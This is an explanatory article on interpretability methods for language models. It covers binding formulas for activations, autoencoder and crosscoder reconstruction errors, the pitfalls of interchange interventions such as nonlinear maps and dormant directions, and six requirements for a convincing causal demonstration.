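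For example, suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we ignore the verb and list the subject's numbers first, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). Without roles, the word vectors would simply be added, and both sentences would become (4, 3).

The researchers applied this to GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's openly available model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. For each task, they fitted the formula to the model's activations at all 25 layers, then replaced the activations for the whole input, except the unchanging instructions, with the formula's approximations. With roles tailored to each task, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. Whatever the formula left out therefore made little difference to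 whether the model solved these problems.

They also changed the structure directly. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for "polite" in its old role and added the term for it in its new one. The model then had to rewrite the sentence in another tense as though the economists were polite. Edits succeeded 98 percent of the time when they moved an adjective and 89 percent when they moved a prepositional phrase. The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 percent.

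When the researchers edited only the activations of the token in question, changing a word still worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much worse. Information about a word's identity seems to stay near that word, while information about structure spreads to later tokens. An autoencoder applied only to the word "polite" could therefore represent "polite" accurately and still miss much of the model's information about whom it describes.

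### One feature for each pair

For any single sentence, a list of linear features could replace binding. Instead of one feature for "cats", the dictionary would need one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". The formula is a sum over pairs of a filler and a role, so each pair already has its own direction. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built autoencoders with exactly one feature per pair. On sentences with a fixed structure, these autoencoders explained an average of 96 percent of the variance across six language and embedding models (embedding models turn a whole text into one vector).

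Their results on recurrent networks also show that the variance an approximation explains can be a poor measure of how well it preserves behavior. They trained the networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, approximated the networks' internal summaries with the formula, and had the networks produce their outputs from the approximations. The formula explained about 94 percent of the variance, but the outputs were correct 99.97 percent of the time. The missing 6 percent had little effect on the outputs, whereas a missing 1 percent was enough to lose the second letter in the toy network.

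Ordinary linear probes could not fully decode the numbers stored in some of these networks, but the formula still reproduced the networks' outputs almost perfectly. This suggests that a binding formula can describe at least some representations on which separate linear readouts fail.

The list of pairs grows quickly. For 20 possible numbers in six positions, it requires 120 features, while the formula needs only 20 vectors for numbers and six for positions. The list also treats "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated, so you can't learn anything about one from the other.

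McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks represent the pairs as unrelated. They fitted the formula with certain pairs left out, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on sequences that contained them. If the networks had an unrelated direction for each pair, the formula could place the left-out letters correctly only by chance. With three left-out pairs there are six possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. When several pairs were left out, the formula did much better than chance in nearly all the small networks, and it also did better than chance on the sentence representations of large language models.

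Pair features may be enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer about a particular sentence. They don't explain why it can handle combinations that the researcher hasn't catalogued. The relation between fillers and roles makes a difference to that ability.

Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to change the subject in activations from three language models. Adding the difference that the formula predicts had almost the same effects as copying the activation from another sentence, with correlations above 0.999. This is good evidence that the formula identifies what matters about the subject, but weaker evidence about the residual, because the intervention left everything the formula misses in place.

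### When the reconstruction works better than the original

Some experiments seem to show that behavior survives large reconstruction errors. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) studied two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, the base model and one trained further with reinforcement learning to call external tools. The researchers trained crosscoders on both versions. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for the activations of two models.

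The researchers trained 48 crosscoders with different dictionary sizes, sparsity limits and ways of dividing the features between the two models. For each crosscoder, they replaced the activations with its reconstructions and counted how often the model named a suitable tool on 100 test prompts. The trained model's score rose from 19 percent to an average of 50.1 percent, and it rose with all 48 crosscoders. The size of the gain was almost uncorrelated (0.08) with how accurately a crosscoder reconstructed the activations.

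The researchers suggest that reconstruction removes noise and keeps the few features that matter for calling tools. If so, the result supports ignoring the residual e. But removing the residual raised the score from about 19 percent, so the residual does affect how often this model names a suitable tool. A researcher who wants to explain why the trained model succeeds only 19 percent of the time can't use the reconstruction as a stand-in, because the reconstruction succeeds more often.

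Noise removal doesn't fully explain the base model's results. Its score rose from zero to 6.8 percent, although it hadn't been trained to use tools. The researchers think that joint training put some of the trained model's ability into the shared part of the dictionary, and that reconstruction then passed it on to the base model. If so, reconstruction did more than remove noise. The crosscoders were also trained on equal numbers of ordinary texts and tool-use examples, which may have biased their reconstructions toward tool use.

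The low correlation shows that reconstruction error was a poor guide to behavior among these crosscoders. It doesn't show that what they left out was unimportant, since crosscoders with similar total errors may have left out different things. The estimate is also uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.21 to 0.36, and with 100 prompts a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, which would make any real relation look weaker.

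The same study offers better evidence that a linear feature matters. When the researchers amplified a single feature of the trained model at layer 13, the score rose by 65 points on 40 prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 48 to 82. Like other steering results, this one doesn't show that the residual has no effect.

McCoy and colleagues found a similar improvement. They trained small decoders to recover a sentence from a language model's activation at the period that ends it. On sentences of varied structure, the decoders were often much more accurate with the formula's approximation than with the real activation. The researchers think the real activations contain the same structure in a noisier form. If they are right, the residual causes some of the decoders' mistakes. But these decoders weren't part of the language model, so the result doesn't show how the model responds to the noise.

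### The results by explanandum

Sorting these findings by what each experiment can explain resolves the apparent contradictions between some of them. Each row of the table covers one thing to be explained and one structure that the explanation might omit.

| Explanandum | Candidate for omission | What happened | Can the explanation omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well Gemma 2 predicts text on average | Nonlinear error | Leaving it out raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size | No |
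| Which day or month Mistral and Llama answer | Position on the circle | Changing it changed the answer | No, though one feature per day may be enough |
| Which hour Llama 3.1 predicts | Position between two days | Changing it moved the prediction by about a minute | Yes |
| Whether GPT-OSS solves six kinds of problem | Whatever the binding formula misses | Accuracy fell by at most about 2.4 points | Largely |
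| Whom an adjective describes in GPT-OSS | The adjective's role | Changing it changed the output as intended in 98 percent of tests | No, though one feature per pair may be enough |
| How networks represent new combinations | The relation between fillers and roles | A formula that includes it usually predicted unfamiliar pairs better than guessing | No |
| How often Qwen2.5 names a suitable tool | Whatever the crosscoders miss | Replacing the activation raised the score from 19 to 50 percent | No |

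The results in every row are averages over many inputs, whereas the best case for linear features was about single outputs, such as one refusal or one reply in French. A rise in average loss doesn't show how often the residual changes which token the model ranks highest. On Gemma, the nonlinear error could raise the loss by making the model less confident in tokens it would have chosen anyway.

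## How an intervention can mislead about what matters

Researchers use all of these experiments to infer how a network works from its response to an artificial change, and the inference can be wrong. A network may respond exactly as an explanation predicts even though the explanation is false. It may also not respond even though the changed part matters to its normal behavior. Either case could lead a researcher to wrongly call a set of linear features sufficient or the residual e irrelevant.

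Much of the research on these mistakes uses one task, in which a model reads "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a peach to" and should continue with "Anna". One proposed explanation is that the model works out whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair, and then gives the other name. To test this, researchers replace the part of the activation that supposedly carries this position with the same part from a sentence in which the repeated name came first. If the explanation is right, the model should then answer "Tom".

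### Maps that can match anything

Researchers usually find the relevant part of the activation with distributed alignment search, which trains an alignment map to convert the activation into new coordinates. The map is normally a rotation, so each coordinate is the activation's strength along one direction. The experimenter swaps one coordinate between two inputs and converts the result back into an activation. Training adjusts the map so that the network gives the answers the explanation predicts after a swap. The interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce those answers.

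The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction one can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task, under fairly weak conditions. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose every sentence produces a different activation. Then some map converts each activation into two coordinates, the position of the repeated name and a complete record of the sentence.
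2. An experimenter replaces the position "second" with "first". The result combines "first" with the record of a sentence in which the repeated name came second.
3. No real sentence produces this combination, so nothing determines which activation it should correspond to. Whoever builds the map can choose one that makes the network answer "Tom".

Every swap then succeeds, even if the network never works out the position of the repeated name. The proof requires that distinct inputs have distinct activations, that every possible output come from some activation, that the inputs be countable, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.

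A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a three-layer network to judge whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that either both pairs contained equal vectors or neither did. Linear maps located the two equality judgments well in the early layers but much less well in the third, while flexible nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. This doesn't establish that the third layer stores the judgments nonlinearly, because in the best of five runs the most flexible maps also reached over 80 percent interchange accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. On the task with the names, they were nearly perfect on randomly initialized Pythia language models.

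The maps did not succeed for an algorithm that copied the first vector. They stayed near 50 percent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited size.

They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps avoids these empty matches, but she has assumed that the network stores the variable linearly, so her success can't show that linear features are all the network uses. If she allows any map, a nonlinear explanation will outperform a linear one on almost any network, so that result is uninformative. A flexible map trained on the residual e could probably make it look important to nearly any behavior. Resampling e avoids this particular problem because it doesn't train a map to make the swaps succeed.

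One possible solution is to limit how complicated the map may be. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, eight-layer maps matched the algorithm throughout training and even before it began. Linear maps approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear storage but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally. Researchers who used probes faced the same question years earlier and never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

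Another check is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If the map does equally well on that network, the result reflects the map. A better result on the trained network shows that training made the variable easier to extract, but not that the network uses it as the explanation claims.

The third is to test whether the map generalizes. The 80 percent figure came from inputs that the researchers had kept out of training, but when they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. A random split of the data was therefore too weak a test. The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in ways that are irrelevant according to the explanation.

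### Reaching the output by an unused route

Interventions can still mislead when maps are restricted to single directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output always equals x. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second would if it varied, but it is always zero.

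Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the source's strength along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as one would expect if the direction carried x. But the network normally carries x to the output in the third number, which the swap didn't change. The swap used the difference between the inputs in the first number, which is disconnected from the output, to change the second, which is normally inactive.

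The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Earlier work had found that the multilayer perceptron in layer 8 contributes little to this task. The perceptron computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this perceptron and another in the running sum that passes between layers. They measured how much a swap along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 percent removes the preference and more than 100 percent reverses it.

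| What they copied | In the block | In the running sum |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that later computations read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The effect mostly disappears without the disconnected part of the direction, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. Someone who saw only the 46.7 percent would therefore wrongly conclude that the block carries the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a larger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any unused block between two parts of a model that communicate through the running sum.

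Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about the geometry of the network. They object that the test would also reject good explanations. In the three-number network, the third number carries x, but if we keep only the part of its direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5.

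This objection depends on how one does the swap. The shortened vector has a length of about 0.45, and swapping along a direction normally means rescaling it to length 1 first. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that it would make it worse. The rescaled direction is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so the good direction passes the test. However, the misleading direction yields the same rescaled vector and passes too, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the three coordinates turns each direction into the other, so their case has to rest on GPT-2.

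Wu and colleagues also note that swapping the direction in the GPT-2 block made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They warn that a percentage reduction in the score gap can exaggerate an effect, because moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 percent. The warning is fair in general, but GPT-2 typically favored the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 percent reduction in the score gap would lower those odds to roughly 6 or 7 to 1. The direction therefore affects the model's confidence but hardly changes which name it chooses.

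Another objection concerns a separate experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained a direction for a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, and Wu and colleagues reasonably say that such a direction may only return the source's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the task with the names, where the test used new names, objects and sentence templates.

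The two groups agree about most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues got about the same 4 percent in the block, and 70 percent in the running sum. The directions in the block are real and might be useful for steering, but an explanation of how GPT-2 picks a name on ordinary text can leave the block out.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check, which compares the effect of copying along each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. Suppose the source activation differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output rises by one for each unit increase in either number. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Copying only the strength along the direction (0.92, 0.38) changes the activation by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.2. The extra comes from changing the second number, which is the same for both inputs. For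 small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction.

They trace most of the excess to the usual objective for training the directions, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. In a small Qwen model that judged a movie review, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as changing the whole input did. Training the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess across fourteen models. In the table, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues count as a success exceeds the whole activation by about 17 points.

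The same reasoning applies to features and the residual, though Tanyel and Ayvaz don't discuss autoencoders. Suppose an experimenter swaps all the feature strengths F, keeps the base input's residual e, and finds a larger effect than she gets from swapping the whole activation. If the changes are small, the difference in e between the two inputs must change the output in the opposite direction. The larger effect is then evidence that the residual matters, even though it looks like unusually strong evidence for the features.

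But the whole activation is an imperfect standard. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, copying the activations for only two words moved the answer about 20 percent further than changing the whole input did. An activation from one sentence placed among activations from another may lie outside the network's usual range. Setting e to zero carries the same risk, because e is practically never zero when the network runs normally.

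### Effects that read as zero

The mistakes so far have been false positives, but tests can also miss real effects. These false negatives are especially dangerous for claims about the residual e, because we conclude that e doesn't matter when a test shows no effect.

Other components can compensate for a change, so removing a component may seem to do nothing unless the experimenter also freezes its backups. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found such backups in large language models. Whether the result without freezing is a mistake depends on what is being explained. It correctly shows that the answer would survive the removal, but it gives a false account of how the network actually produced the answer.

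Averaging can also hide effects, as it did in the network that multiplied a by q. Measuring the size of the change on each input before averaging avoids this. The total variation distance D measures that size and is never negative, so changes on different inputs cannot cancel.

Opposite effects can also cancel inside a single activation. Two directions in the GPT-2 block might both carry the position of the repeated name but push the output opposite ways, so copying the whole activation would miss both. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because near-perfect cancellation should be rare and random weights produce similar directions.

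An intervention can have no measured effect because a later step in the network cuts off the change it makes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, reports a case. The audit found the autoencoder direction closest to each known feature in small artificial networks, then steered along it to see whether the feature's output rose. Closeness ignored sign, so a direction that pointed the opposite way still counted as a match. In one check, the matched direction had a weight of −0.82 on the feature's output, and the first version of the test pushed along it with the wrong sign. Leaving aside the constant term, a push of −1 gives an output of 0.82, while a push of +1 gives −0.82, which the network's ReLU step replaces with zero. The output was already zero because the feature was absent, so the test measured an effect of exactly 0.0.

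Looking only at which token a language model chooses similarly misses changes too small to alter the choice. Most swaps in the GPT-2 block left the chosen name unchanged. But if swapping each of three components removed nearly half of the leading token's advantage, swapping all three could reverse the choice, even though swapping any one alone would not.

### Well-located features that do nothing

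The audit's main finding is that some directions are in the right place but never become active. Bal trained a small network that compressed 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. He then trained autoencoders with 128 directions on its activations. Because he had built the features, he could compare each one with the closest autoencoder direction.

In the better autoencoder, all 22 features had a close match. Two of the matched directions had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with their true features, where 1 means that two directions coincide. But both had a strength of zero on all 500 inputs that contained the feature, so removing them changed nothing.

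This happened because the network had stored two features in superposition, pointing in opposite directions along one line, as in the smallest toy model, where W = (1, −1). The autoencoder learned one direction for the line. Its strengths can't be negative, so that direction was active for one feature and never for the other. Unless the remaining directions make up for it, the other feature's contribution goes into e, even though the dictionary contains almost exactly the right line.

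Ablation and steering gave conflicting results for one of the two features. Removing the matched direction did nothing, but forcing it to a negative strength raised the feature's output about 310 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average. A researcher who used only ablation would have called the direction irrelevant. One who used only steering would have thought it an excellent feature, although it can only control the feature and can't be used to detect it.

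How often this happens is unclear. The audit's abstract says that up to 77 percent of the features that passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, had no effect in a deliberately poor autoencoder. But that is 17 of all 22 closest pairs, and the paper identifies only one of those 17 as having passed. In a stricter rerun, the rate was 3 of 18 for the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 for the good one. Bal also checked a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small against 83 concepts. Under a looser standard, only seven had a reasonable match, and one of the seven was never active. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 60 percent. The rerun used one training run per autoencoder, so the audit's rates are weak evidence about large models, but the mechanism requires only two opposite features and strengths that can't be negative.

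### What a convincing demonstration would contain

Suppose a researcher claims that a "French" feature determines whether a model replies in French and that e doesn't matter. No single test would exclude all of these mistakes, but six requirements together would exclude most of them.

1. **An explanandum and a tolerance, both fixed in advance.** She should state whether she wants to explain the language of the reply or its probability, on which inputs, and how large a change she will accept. This prevents her from switching to an easier question after a failure, and it would have settled in advance whether the 46.7 percent or the 4.2 percent mattered in GPT-2.

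2. **Residuals resampled from natural values.** Replacing e with residuals from other inputs, instead of with zero, guards against activations outside the usual range and against a residual that happens to be harmless at zero. Some combinations of F and e will still be unnatural, so she should include residuals from inputs with similar features. She should record the change on each input so that opposite effects can't cancel, and repeat the test with later components frozen to detect compensation.

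3. **Interchange on held-out inputs.** These should differ from the training inputs in topic, vocabulary and format, which guards against a map that has memorized its examples. Comparing each swap with a swap of the whole activation would reveal inflated effects. She should also check that the feature is active when the text is French, since a direction can be in the right place and never respond.

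4. **A random-network control.** Running the same procedure on a network with random weights guards against flexible maps and against effects that follow from geometry alone. For a claim about one block, randomizing only that block is more informative, as the result in GPT-2 shows.

5. **A nonlinear rival explanation.** Without one, the success of linear features may only reflect the fact that she considered nothing else. The rival could be a position on a curve, with about as many adjustable numbers as the linear account, and it has to face the same held-out inputs and the same random network. Otherwise its flexibility alone could make it win.

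6. **A search for worst cases.** Random sampling can miss a rare residual that changes the language of the reply, so she should look for the most damaging one. The search needs a limit, because a large enough change to e will alter the output of almost any network. She could restrict it to residuals that occur on real text, including text that someone wrote to cause trouble.
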